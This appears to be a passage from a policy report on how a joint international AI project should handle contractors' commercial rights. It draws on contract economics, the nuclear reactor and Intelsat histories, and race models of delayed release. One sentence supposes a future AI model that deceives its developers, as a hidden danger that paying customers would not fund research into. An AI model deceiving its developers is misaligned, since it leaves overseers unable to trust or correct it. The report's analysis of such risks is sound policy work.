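A lab whose rivals can copy its models within months has to keep improving them to stay ahead. It also gains less from its lead, because cheaper imitations soon take some of its customers.

There is some evidence of this second effect. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. It also notes that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. But OpenRouter isn't typical of the market, since most people who use Claude don't go through it. Anthropic's revenue also rose 47 percent in the quarter when Moonshot released Kimi K3, so the reward for leading hasn't obviously shrunk yet.

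Gan's formula gives a rough sense of the balance, although Gan doesn't apply it to leaks of this kind. In the three-lab baseline, the hurdle for accepting a month's delay is 8.25 percent, and a higher hurdle means a faster race.

| Effect of leakage | Hurdle (% a month) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.25 |
| A fourth lab joins as an equal | 10.6 |
| The winner's prize halves | 5.75 |
| Both | 7.1 |

If a fourth lab joined, the prize would have to fall by about 37 percent to leave the pace unchanged, and it would have to fall relative to the labs' ordinary businesses. If cheap copies reduced every lab's income by the same fraction, the hurdle wouldn't change, because the winner's income would still exceed the losers' by the same proportion.

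A lab that copies rivals' models counts as a full fourth lab only if it can overtake them. Distillation mostly helps a follower catch up, though Epoch AI notes that a lab close behind is better placed to jump ahead with an idea of its own. A lab that only copies should slow the leaders down, because it takes profits from them without threatening to finish first. It would slow them much less than the instant sharing in Gan's ideal version of open source, because distillation passes on only some capabilities, after a delay, and mostly from leaders to followers.

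A government that set the project's pace itself would hurry mainly because of a foreign rival, and a smaller commercial prize wouldn't remove that reason. If sales cut the project's lead from six months to three, it could pause for only half as long before the rival caught up. So leakage looks worse for a project under firm government control than for one whose contractors choose their own speed.

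A rival that relies on distillation would also slow down when the project paused, because it would have no better model to copy. Losing a lead to distillation is therefore less dangerous than losing the same lead to a rival's own research. Theft of the weights is worse than distillation, because the thief can keep training the model without the project.

Cases where a lab cuts off access could provide better evidence. If followers depend on copying, their lag should grow most in the abilities that the leaders stop selling. The longer lag in cyber abilities fits this, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes safeguards that greatly reduce how much its strongest models will help with harmful cyber tasks. But the cyber estimate comes from different tests and a later date than the overall estimate, and the followers may have put less work into cyber abilities.

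To find out how leaders respond, researchers would need to compare the share of compute that leading labs gave to capability research before and after a strong open-weight release. A falling share would suggest that the smaller reward mattered more than the pressure, and a rising share would suggest the opposite. Researchers would need data from several such releases, because the labs' total compute is growing so fast that a single change could have many causes. Governments' reactions would need separate study. According to Lawfare, the measures in the White House's April memo include sharing information about distillation attacks and helping companies coordinate against them, which would protect the American lead without requiring anyone to go faster.

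## How would outside customers change a contractor's work for the project?

A contractor that sells AI models has to please both its customers and the project, and the two won't always want the same work. Customers pay for abilities they can test themselves. The project would also want the contractor to look for hidden dangers, share what it found and say when a model wasn't ready. Economists have studied this kind of divided attention in teachers, sales staff and prison companies. Their results suggest that outside sales would do most harm where the project finds it hardest to tell good work from bad.

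### When one kind of work is easier to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model. A client hires someone who divides their effort among several tasks. The worker willingly does a certain amount for a fixed wage and does more if paid for results. For example, if a school pays teachers for test scores, they may teach what is on the test and neglect curiosity and writing. When the neglected task is essential, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the school can measure test scores perfectly.

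An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to a lab. The lab has 100 units of research effort and puts c of them into capability and s into safety. The work is worth √(s × c) to the project, so it is worth nothing if the lab puts no effort into one of the tasks. On a flat fee, a lab that cares only about money has no reason to prefer either task. It will split its effort evenly if the project asks, which gives a value of 50. Once customers start to pay for capability, the same lab moves all 100 units there and the value falls to zero.

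Real labs also do safety work out of conscience or to protect their reputations. Suppose these motives make one more unit of safety work worth 50/s to a lab already doing s units. If customers pay p for each unit of capability work, the lab shifts its effort until the two rewards are equal, at s = 50/p.

| Customers' reward for capability (p) | Safety work | Capability work | Value to the project |
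|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 43 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 33 |

The project can't fix this by paying for safety, because it can't see how much safety work it gets. It could instead take away part of the reward for capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best payment for a measurable task is sometimes negative, and for a lab this could be a royalty. If customers paid 2 per unit and the project took half, the lab would go back to splitting its work evenly between safety and capability.

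Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask when an employer should let an employee run a side business. They assume that the employer can forbid an activity more easily than limit it, and that time spent on it reduces the time spent on the employer's work. Under these assumptions, the employer should be strictest where its own work is hard to measure and reward. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to keep working for the employer.

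By this reasoning, a joint project could let the company that builds its data centres sell to anyone, since it is easy to check whether a data centre works. The project should be much more reluctant to let the lab in charge of safety research sell to outside customers. Better safety tests would weaken the case for banning those sales, because the project could then pay for safety directly.

The model also implies that the value of an outside business is a poor guide to whether to allow it. In one example, the employer should permit the less valuable of two private activities because the more valuable one would take too much of the employee's attention. So the enormous value of AI products is a good reason for somebody to sell them, but not necessarily a reason to let the lab that the project relies on for safety work do it.

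Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics manufacturers, which sold through either their own staff or independent agents who could also sell other firms' products. Difficulty in measuring what each salesperson sold was the best predictor that a manufacturer used its own staff.

### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should hire a contractor rather than use its own employees. The manager of a public service can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. The contract is too vague to prevent the cuts or require the improvements.

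A contractor keeps what it saves and ignores the harm to quality. Suppose one more hour spent looking for savings costs $300, saves $1,000 and does $900 of harm to the service. The contractor gains $700 and the public loses $900, for a net loss of $200. A government employee would need permission for the cut, so the government would consider the harm. But employees also have weaker reasons to look for savings or improvements, because they receive less of the gain and the government can replace them. In this model, contractors therefore cost less, but their quality may be higher or lower.

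In Hart and colleagues' model, the government is the contractor's only customer. Adding other customers, which they don't do, would have two opposite effects. A lab would look harder for ways to do the project with fewer researchers, because it could use the rest to build products. But it would also have more reason to make improvements that outside customers would buy. In the original model, a contractor has to bargain with the government over each improvement and gets half the gain. A lab that could also sell the improvement to businesses would get more.

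Hart and colleagues favour private contractors for weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and benefits from contractors' inventiveness. They favour public employees for foreign policy and the armed forces, where a government can't specify in advance what it will need. A joint project would involve both kinds of work. Training a model to a stated level of ability is fairly close to building a weapon to a specification. Deciding whether to continue after a worrying test result is closer to foreign policy, and a project could keep that decision for its own officials even if it contracted out everything else.

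Stockholm's ambulances provide an unusually good test of the theory because dispatchers send public or private crews without regard to ownership. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compare patients who called from the same city block. Private crews responded to a dispatch 8 percent faster and reached the patient 7 percent faster. The contracts covered response times but not deaths, and patients who got a private ambulance were 1.4 percent more likely to die within three years, or about 420 extra deaths for each year of service. Private crews also left 32 percent more patients at home. The likely cause is staffing, since the private firms relied more on overtime and temporary workers and gave less training.

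Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that the value of the lives lost was well above the money saved. They report that other evidence on private health care is mixed. Private nursing homes in Sweden had lower mortality than public ones, perhaps because residents could choose between them. The ambulance study supports the idea that contractors neglect what the contract omits, but it doesn't test the effect of a second market.

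### Where the conflicts would arise

The project and outside customers would most obviously compete for the contractor's staff and compute. A project that supplied its own chips could log what they were used for, but staff would be harder to control. A contract can require 500 researchers and name a few leaders, but it can't ensure that the lab sends its most inventive people or that they save their best ideas for the project. A lab whose own product was falling behind would be tempted to call some of them back.

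Findings are even easier to hold back. If a lab's product team discovers a cheaper way to train models, giving it to the project may also mean giving it to every other contractor. The same applies to safety research that would make a product more attractive. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and that fear of antitrust law can deter them even if the fear is unfounded. Felstead lists ways labs could cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents and near-misses, and sharing compute for safety work. Governments could settle the antitrust question in the law that set up the project, but a lab would still have a commercial reason to share as little as possible.

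Customers could also influence what the project works on. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) reports that businesses now use AI mostly for software engineering and back-office work. A contractor that expected to sell the project's next model would have a reason to recommend training it to write code. The member governments might want that too. But writing software is also a large part of AI research, and MacAskill's draft treaty treats the ability to automate that research as the main danger to control. The most profitable direction could therefore be one the project had particular reason to approach slowly.

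The worst conflict of interest would be over advice on when a model is safe to sell. A contractor with commercial rights would lose money every week that its product waited, and its staff would know the model better than any official. Taking away those rights wouldn't necessarily make the advice neutral. If the project sold the model itself and the contractor sold a competing one, the contractor would gain by advising the project to delay its release.

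### Do customers want safe models?

The best reply is that customers also want models to be safe, or at least reliable. If customers in the numerical example also pay q for each unit of safety work, the lab settles at s = 50/(p − q). With p at 2 and q at 1, it goes back to an even split. The split therefore depends on how much more customers pay for capability than for safety.

Gertz and Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of people in industry, government and civil society about how AI companies will make money. They expect demand for safety to vary a good deal between markets.

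| Market | Why buyers would want safety | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Legal duties, reputation, and technical staff who watch for odd behaviour | Buyers can't easily tell which product is safer |
| Consumers | Concern for their own data | Buyers have little reason to care about harm to others |
| Governments | Errors can kill, and the state bears much of the cost of a catastrophe | Officials may ask labs to remove safeguards |
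| A lab's own use | Fewer people have access, which limits misuse | Outsiders can't see the risks, and the lab may build fewer safeguards |

People in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest market, and businesses already provide most of Anthropic's revenue. Gertz and Kilcrease think this could start the kind of race to the top that Hadshar and Davidson describe, but doubt that buyers have the information they need. Labs publish "model cards" that describe each new model and its risks, but the cards follow no common standard and are written mainly for AI developers, so a company choosing between two products can't easily use them to compare the risks.

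Even a well-informed customer would reward only part of what the project needs. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or invent figures, but it has much less reason to pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its developers, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Labs would then shift their safety work from hidden dangers to visible reliability, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies. Some protections also cost money each time a model runs. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards take up 5 to 16 percent of the compute used to serve leading models.

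Gertz and Kilcrease's analysis does count against a complete ban on sales, however. If nobody could sell a model, only government and internal users would have it. There would be no business customers, who at least have reasons to complain about unreliable products, and the model would receive much less of the outside scrutiny that comes with a public release. Gertz and Kilcrease want companies to tell the government about severe risks from their internal models, and a joint project that kept its models private would need a similar rule.

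Outside income could also make a contractor more willing to report failures and refuse dangerous requests, which a lab that depended on one government for all its revenue might hesitate to do. Governments do make such requests. Gertz and Kilcrease describe Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a conflict over whether the government can have safeguards relaxed. Anthropic could risk losing that contract because it was tiny compared with its other sales. The same independence would let a lab ignore the project's reasonable demands, so it helps only when the lab's judgement is better than the government's.

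### Would rules and firewalls be enough?

Governments already deal with contractors who have conflicting interests. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule three US agencies proposed that January, lists the main kinds of conflict. "Impaired objectivity" means a company has an interest that could bias its advice, as when a lab judges whether its own product is safe. "Biased ground rules" means a company influences the terms of a competition it then enters, as a lab could if it designed the safety test for every contractor's model. "Unequal access to information" means a company has government information its competitors lack, such as what it learned about other labs' methods on the project.

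The proposal treats firewalls, which stop information passing between teams, as a remedy for unequal access to information. A firewall would do little about impaired objectivity, because the company earns the same from an early release whichever team gives the advice. Agencies could also ask several contractors for advice, bar a contractor from certain future work, or accept the risk if the benefits outweigh it. Asking a rival lab to review a model might work quite well, as long as the rival had no right to sell it.

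These rules would need a lot of adapting for a joint project. The proposal exempts purchases of commercial products, and its tests of unfair advantage concern competition for government contracts, so a lab could probably use what it had learned on the project to win private customers without breaking the rules. The government also did not adopt the proposal in its 2025 overhaul of procurement rules. Officials left it to a separate process, according to *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe.

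Defence rules are stricter about advice. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* requires officials to get advice on the design of a major weapons program from sources independent of its contractor. A company that sets the test requirements or evaluates the results generally can't help build the weapon. A company that manages a large program on the department's behalf can't have a direct financial interest in building any part of it, unless it won that work through a fair competition or a process it didn't control.

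The Department of Defense can make an exception for an adviser whose expertise it needs, if the adviser can still be objective. For AI, that exception could easily become routine, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the labs that sell them. A joint project that wanted independent advice would probably have to hire and train its own evaluators and give them enough compute to run their own tests.

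If a lab put safety and product work in separate teams, safety staff who owned company stock would still gain from product sales. Anthropic's employees own a lot of its stock, and a firewall between teams wouldn't stop the price from rising when the company sold more. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving hard-to-measure tasks to one person and easy-to-measure tasks to another, with strong rewards for results only for the second. To follow that advice, a lab would have to pay its safety team in something other than its own stock. It would also have to let the team publish or report bad news without asking the product team's managers.

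Finance offers some evidence on this kind of separation. In 2003, US regulators reached a settlement with ten large investment banks whose analysts had recommended shares in companies the banks wanted as clients. The banks had to separate analysts from bankers and stop basing analysts' pay on banking business. Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira, Rong Wang and Tzachi Zach found that analysts whose banks had ties to a company no longer rated it more favourably than other analysts did, but were still reluctant to rate it unfavourably. If safety teams behaved the same way, they might no longer praise a model too early but still hesitate to call it unsafe. The reforms changed pay as well as access to information, so the result doesn't show how well a firewall works alone.

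Audits can help when the contract says what to look for and someone acts on the results. Hart and colleagues describe a privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey where a riot broke out in 1995. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but the company still employed former warehouse guards. Government officials worked on site, but the company told its guards not to share information with them and encouraged their agency to reassign an officer who had complained. The agency didn't do all it could to enforce the contract. A project that depended on a single lab would find enforcement even harder, because it couldn't easily replace the lab halfway through.

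Barring the contractor from selling the project's models, and perhaps having separate companies sell them, would remove its reason to rush them to market. But most of the other conflicts would remain if the contractor could still sell models of its own. A lab that earned a fixed fee from the project's model and billions from its own models would have a strong reason to reserve its best people and ideas for its own. Letting it sell the project's model would at least give it a financial reason to make that model good. So a ban on selling the project's models seems likely to improve a contractor's work only if the contractor has no competing frontier models or gives them up.

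## What happened when earlier public projects let their contractors sell?

American companies learned to build nuclear reactors under government contracts and then competed to sell power stations. Private companies also competed to build communications satellites, but an international organisation, Intelsat, owned the satellites and sold their capacity.

### How reactor makers got the right to sell

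At first, contractors could sell almost nothing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), control of all reactor fuel and kept research secret unless the AEC released it. The Act also banned patents on nuclear energy, which went further than the patent terms of the wartime atomic contracts.

Westinghouse and General Electric (GE) worked for the AEC on these terms in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Westinghouse developed the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, and the reactor's land-based prototype started up in 1953. DeLeon's (1979) comparison of reactor development in six countries, *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, traces the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its fuel, largely to this naval program.

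The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies see secret reactor research, patent inventions other than weapons, and own power stations under licence. The AEC kept its monopoly on producing the fuel. That year it agreed with Westinghouse and a Pittsburgh utility to build a 60-megawatt power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which they finished in late 1957. The AEC paid for and owned the reactor, so Shippingport was more a public demonstration than a sale.

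For several years after companies gained the right to sell reactors, they sold very few. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Energy Department, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered research money and fuel to utilities that would build demonstration plants. GE and Westinghouse told Congress that they wouldn't sell reactors while an accident could bankrupt them, and in 1957 Congress capped their customers' liability. By the lowest estimate cited in the study, the cap was worth about $14 billion up to 2005, slightly more than the AEC spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. Even with this help, orders had dried up by 1962.

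### Selling below cost

The problem was price. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, report that a coal plant then cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt of capacity, while the last two light-water plants with an AEC subsidy cost their owners about $180. In December 1963 GE agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy. Under this "turnkey" contract, GE was responsible for the whole plant, including licensing, and handed it over ready to run at a fixed price. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. By the time GE withdrew the offer in June 1966, the two companies had sold 13 turnkey plants, including the two subsidised ones.

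GE and Westinghouse lost a great deal of money on the 13 plants. Montgomery and Quirk calculate from cost estimates the AEC published in 1974 that the plants cost $2.33 billion to build, but the utilities reported costs of only $1.25 billion. The difference implies a loss of $608 million for GE and $471 million for Westinghouse. Montgomery and Quirk call these figures educated guesses, but executives at the two companies also put their combined losses at around $1 billion.

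In return, the companies got a market and the leading positions in it. Smaller manufacturers couldn't afford such losses. Gillespie and colleagues count 14 companies that tried to supply power reactors and only four that sold any beyond the demonstration program. GE and Westinghouse reactors still made up about 80 percent of American nuclear capacity in 2016.

Utilities kept ordering plants after fixed-price offers ended. The table uses Montgomery and Quirk's figures. The cost estimates exclude turnkey plants and are not adjusted for inflation.

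| Year of order | Reactors ordered | First cost estimate ($ per kilowatt) | Estimate in April 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 21 | 122 | 429 |
| 1967 | 31 | 148 | 539 |
| 1968 | 16 | 156 | 578 |
| 1969 | 8 | 208 | 701 |

General inflation of 67 percent between 1968 and 1976 explains only a small part of the increase. Costs rose even more for later plants. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the real cost per kilowatt was 440 percent higher for plants begun in 1974 and 1975 than for those begun in 1966 and 1967.

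The reactors also grew quickly. Those ordered in 1965 averaged nearly 700 megawatts and those ordered in 1967 more than 850, and by the mid-1970s a typical order was for 1,000 or more. Oyster Creek didn't start commercial operation until late 1969. By the time the first full-scale plants were running, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, although the country's power reactors had totaled only 2 gigawatts at the end of 1968.

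The companies expected large reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt than small ones. A government study that Gillespie and colleagues summarise found that this would have been true if large reactors had been built as quickly as small ones. But they took longer, and the delays more than cancelled the saving. Utilities couldn't have known this in 1967 from experience, because nobody yet had experience with large reactors.

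### How much of the rush was commercial rivalry?

Utilities clearly ordered plants faster than anyone gained experience operating them. Rivalry between the two former contractors is a good explanation for the turnkey prices. In the usual account, GE expected to lose money on Oyster Creek and hoped to break even after building three such plants, and Westinghouse had to match the price or lose the market. A company with no competitor could have waited to see one large plant work before promising a fixed price for a dozen. But GE also had to compete with coal, so it would have needed a price close to coal's even if Westinghouse had never entered the business.

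Rivalry explains less of the later overruns. Montgomery and Quirk point out that the main causes Westinghouse gave for its losses, such as labour costs rising 30 percent a year, appeared only after 1966. They find no sign that the manufacturers knew about these trends before their customers did. They attribute most of the overruns up to 1970 to shortages and licensing backlogs, and later overruns mainly to new safety and environmental requirements. RAND's *Development and Commercialization of the Light Water Reactor, 1946-1976*, a 1977 history by Robert Perry and colleagues, also gives a large role to events that nobody foresaw when sales began.

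The utilities had their own reasons to buy reactors. Demand for electricity was growing by about 7 percent a year, enough to double in a decade, and coal plants were getting more expensive. Regulators let a utility pass its costs on to customers and earn a return on the capital it invested, so an expensive plant could raise its profits. After 1966 the utilities carried the risk of cost overruns, which made the rush worse because the manufacturers promoting larger reactors had much less to lose from an optimistic estimate.

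Government promotion mattered at least as much as the rivalry between GE and Westinghouse in the early years, and one of the clearest cases of haste had little to do with that rivalry. In 1955 the core of an experimental AEC breeder reactor (a type that makes more fuel than it uses) melted. The AEC's safety advisers wanted more research before anyone built a larger one near Detroit. The AEC's contract with the Detroit group took effect before the licensing hearings finished, and that reactor's core partly melted in 1966. The AEC was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

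Britain is a useful comparison because its reactor makers had little commercial independence. A public authority did the research and treated industry as a supplier, and a single nationalised utility bought the plants. Yet deLeon reports that in February 1955, more than a year before its first large reactor opened, the British government planned 12 more, totalling up to 2,000 megawatts by 1965. After the Suez crisis threatened oil supplies, it raised the target to at least 5,000 megawatts. Britain's gas-cooled design never competed with coal as well as its promoters had projected. Canada's public developer also announced a full-scale plant before finishing its small demonstration reactor, but its design worked well enough for Canadian utilities to adopt it and for Canada to export it.

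Governments can push a technology ahead faster than operating experience supports, even without competition among sellers. Foreign designs seem to have affected the American program mainly through the government, which wanted to keep the country ahead in nuclear technology. Allen (1976), in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, concludes that using advanced technology for national prestige inevitably distorts it. American manufacturers had less to fear from foreign competitors and soon won customers from them. In 1961, a German group chose GE's design over a British one.

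Removing the right to sell would therefore have prevented the below-cost contracts and probably the boom of 1966 and 1967. It might not have prevented a rush to build large reactors, because an American program modeled on Britain's could have ordered too many of them with public money.

### Did early sales fix the wrong design?

Competitors in a race can also settle on a design before anyone has properly tested the alternatives. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this happened with the light-water reactor. Companies learn from each plant they build, and buyers become more confident in the design. A design with an early lead can then beat a better one that arrives later, which economists call technological lock-in. Cowan attributes light water's lead largely to the Navy's early work on it for submarines, where compactness mattered more than cheap electricity.

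The fixed-price contracts widened that lead. In 1963 most of the competing designs in the AEC's demonstration program were unfinished or in technical trouble, and the AEC soon moved its support away from them. But this history also counts against Cowan's argument. Gillespie and colleagues think the alternatives lost mainly because light-water reactors were cheaper and more reliable in the AEC's own trials. The AEC had narrowed the field before commercial competition began, so buyers may have confirmed its choice rather than made a bad one of their own. Canada's success with heavy water suggests that at least one other design deserved a longer trial.

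Public projects can reduce this risk by continuing to develop several designs. *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies* (deLeon, 1976) finds that the most successful countries typically developed more than one type of reactor, and Allen advises keeping research separate from demonstration. In a joint AI project, contractors with sales rights might push for the design they could sell soonest, even if another would be easier to control.

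### Taking a right away: the gas centrifuge

The AEC was much stricter about fuel. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more than the natural share of the isotope that splits easily. The AEC enriched uranium in enormous plants that pumped it as a gas through porous barriers. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning the gas very fast, and it needs far less electricity and space. Centrifuges can also enrich uranium for a bomb, and a centrifuge plant is easier to hide than the older kind.

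During the 1960s a few American companies paid for their own centrifuge research, hoping to eventually sell enriched uranium. In 1967 the AEC told them to stop because it feared private development would spread the technology to other countries. The AEC had its own contractors continue the work in secret. So the government let companies sell reactors but kept for itself the technology most useful for making weapons.

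The companies obeyed, probably in part because they had little to lose. None of them had centrifuge customers, and the AEC controlled both the licences and the secret research they depended on. A government would find it much harder to withdraw a right that already earned billions of dollars a year. A joint project that has doubts about letting contractors sell a model would probably find it easier to refuse permission at the start than to cancel it later.

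But the ban applied only to Americans. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took their designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. By then the AEC had begun to let American companies back into enrichment research. The ban may have delayed the spread of centrifuges, but it couldn't prevent it while close allies were building the same machines. That favours a joint project over a national one, as long as the countries that could build the technology themselves are members. Khan's case also suggests that the project would have to watch its subcontractors closely, even if none of them could sell anything.

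### Intelsat's division of the business

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's draft AI treaty, began by taking the market for international satellite service away from AT&T, the company best placed to win it. In 1960 the American telephone company had told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) judges that letting AT&T go ahead would probably have been the quickest way to get an international service. But the US government wanted influence in poor countries, which it expected AT&T's service to neglect, and it disliked the prospect of a private monopoly.

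In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) to set up a satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of its shares and the public owned the rest. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat. Its members invested capital, paid to use the satellites and shared the returns. They also owned the ground stations in their own countries, and their telephone authorities sold the calls.

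The companies that built Intelsat's satellites had no share of the revenue from calls. They competed for contracts from COMSAT, which managed Intelsat, and Intelsat decided when to order the next satellite. Progress was still fast. The first satellite, launched in 1965, could carry 240 telephone calls at once, and the fourth generation carried about 4,000 from 1971. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Contractors had good reasons to work hard even though someone else owned the network, but the US government's wish for a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space also helped.

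Members were supposed to receive contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies could match the best bids on price and quality. Few European companies could. Hughes Aircraft, an American company, built the first, second and fourth generations of satellites, and TRW, also American, built the third. European governments had put up almost a third of the capital, but most of it went to American manufacturers, which gained experience that would help them win the next contract.

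European members also distrusted the process because COMSAT cast the American votes, managed the organisation and had its own shareholders to please. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States began with about 60 percent of the votes, and major decisions needed another 12.5 percent. After 60 days without agreement, budgets, contracts and launches needed only another 8.5 percent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay a contract but couldn't block it unless one of those three joined them.

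They did have free access to the inventions and technical data that came out of Intelsat's contracts. This access was probably worth less than it looked, because a company that has read a rival's design still lacks the engineers who made it work. A member of a joint AI project might have the same problem if it received the research findings while American labs kept all the experienced staff.

The Europeans got better terms in the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40 percent and gave COMSAT until 1979 to hand over management. They also let contractors keep ownership of their inventions. Members could use an invention for free in Intelsat's own system, but had to pay the owner a fair price to use it for anything else.

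Under such terms a contractor could sell Intelsat's competitors what it had learned. Hughes built Canada's first domestic communications satellite, launched in 1972, and Indonesia's, launched in 1976, which later served neighbouring countries too. Intelsat had paid for only part of Hughes's knowledge, since Hughes had developed its basic design earlier with its own money and NASA's. But by selling to customers outside the project, Hughes did help create alternatives to Intelsat, even though it had no right to sell Intelsat's main service.

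The United States tried to use its control of rockets to limit competition with Intelsat. In 1974 it launched the first of two experimental French-German satellites, called Symphonie, on condition that the owners didn't use them commercially. This protected Intelsat for a while, but it also strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A joint AI project that used its control of chips to limit competition could give outsiders the same reason to develop their own chips.

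Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. Domestic systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Forethought explains that competition in rich countries forced Intelsat's prices down, and its rules against price discrimination meant it had to charge the same low prices in poor countries. After the Cold War, the United States also cared less about winning those countries' loyalty. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. By then it had done most of what its founders wanted, so its decline is weak evidence against the original design.

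### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from reactors is that a company may accept large losses to win a lasting position. If a lab offered to work for a joint project at a very low fee in return for sales rights, the project shouldn't conclude that the lab didn't care about money or that the rights were worth little. MacAskill's organisation would also have the AEC's conflict of interest, because it would both profit from its models and decide when to deploy them. It could be tempted to approve a model too early even if no contractor had commercial rights.

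Reactors, however, improve slowly and cannot be copied. Each took years to build, and GE's customers waited almost six years to see whether Oyster Creek worked. An AI lab can release a finished model to millions of people at once and learn about its ordinary faults within weeks, so a joint project is less likely to commit to dozens of products before anyone has used the first. But reaching the whole market at once also makes a short lead more valuable, so commercial rights are more likely to cause a race than they were in the 1960s. They are also harder to contain, because a rival that copies or steals a model gets a working product, whereas a thief with a reactor design must still build the power station.

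A frontier AI model also differs from a reactor because it could help design its successor. GE gained money and experience from selling power stations, but its engineers still had to do the work on the next one. A contractor with a copy of a frontier model could use it to write code and run experiments for its next model. A joint project would have to limit that internal use separately from sales, because a lab that sold nothing could still gain a large research advantage. Even if the project kept the weights and gave the lab only an account, it would have to check how the lab used the model.

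Intelsat is the better precedent for keeping ownership and sales apart from development, but its members had time to correct the terms they first agreed to. They took nine years to replace the interim agreement and another six to finish moving management away from COMSAT. AI companies now release new models every few months, so the members of a joint project would need to settle the contractors' rights before the first model was ready, or write into the agreement that those rights expire unless the members renew them.

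## Would delaying commercial release slow the race?

A joint project could grant its contractors commercial rights and still make them wait before they sell anything. The labs would keep their market, and the governments would get time to test each model. But "delay" can mean at least three different rules:

1. Under a fixed wait, a lab may sell a model only after a set time, such as six months, has passed since the lab finished it.
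2. Under a common release date, no contractor may sell its new model before a day that is the same for all of them.
3. Under a research wait, a lab may not use a new model to help build the next one until a set time has passed.

A fixed wait and a common date restrict a lab's sales but not its own research. Under a research wait, a lab could sell the model from the first day, but its research would be restricted.

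### Putting a six-month wait into the contest formula

In Gan's model of the contest for the commercial prize, only the gaps between labs' finishing dates matter. A lead of d months multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^(κd), where κ is 7.5 percent a month. Gan doesn't model delayed sales, so the calculation here adds a six-month wait to Gan's formula and assumes that labs start competing for the market on the day they are allowed to sell.

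If every lab waits six months, the gaps between their release dates stay the same, so nobody's odds change. The delay makes the payoffs worth about 1.5 percent less (1 − e^(−0.0025 × 6)) at Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month.

The loss from a delayed release is the same for a fast lab and a slow one, so it gives neither a reason to change its pace. A lab that finishes a month before its rivals can still sell a month before them. In this model, the hurdle for accepting a month of slower development therefore stays at 8.25 percent, even with a two-year wait.

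If only the project's contractors wait, their odds against a rival that doesn't are multiplied by e^(−0.075 × 6), or 0.64. The table shows the effect on two contractors and one outside lab that all finish on the same day. The prize is worth three times a lab's ordinary business, as in Gan's baseline.

| Who waits six months | Each contractor's chance of the prize | Outside lab's chance | Change in a contractor's expected payoff |
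|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33% | 33% | None |
| All three labs | 33% | 33% | −1.5% |
| Only the two contractors | 28% | 44% | −9% |

A wait that binds only the contractors doesn't slow them much either. Finishing a month sooner still raises a contractor's expected payoff by about 2.5 percent through better odds, almost the same as before. The wait mostly moves customers to the outside lab and makes the project's contract less attractive to sign. A project that wrote a wait only into its own contracts would end up in the bottom row. Reaching the middle row would require governments to impose the wait on outside labs by law.

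The formula leaves out revenue and the chips that serve customers. Delaying release would probably reduce both, so labs would have less money for research but could use more of their chips for it.

### A common date works only if nobody can miss it

Suppose one contractor finishes its model in February and another in June, and neither may sell before July 1. The rule would let both start selling on the same day, removing the four-month lead that would otherwise multiply the first lab's odds by 1.35. If both labs were certain to be ready in time, neither would gain customers by hurrying, and the hurdle would fall to the 0.75 percent that Gan finds when there is no contest.

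Labs usually can't be certain they will finish in time for a release date. If the project allowed releases every January and July, a lab that finished on July 2 would have to wait until January, and its odds of beating a rival that had met the July date would fall to 0.64 times what they were. A lab running slightly late would therefore have a strong reason to cut its testing short.

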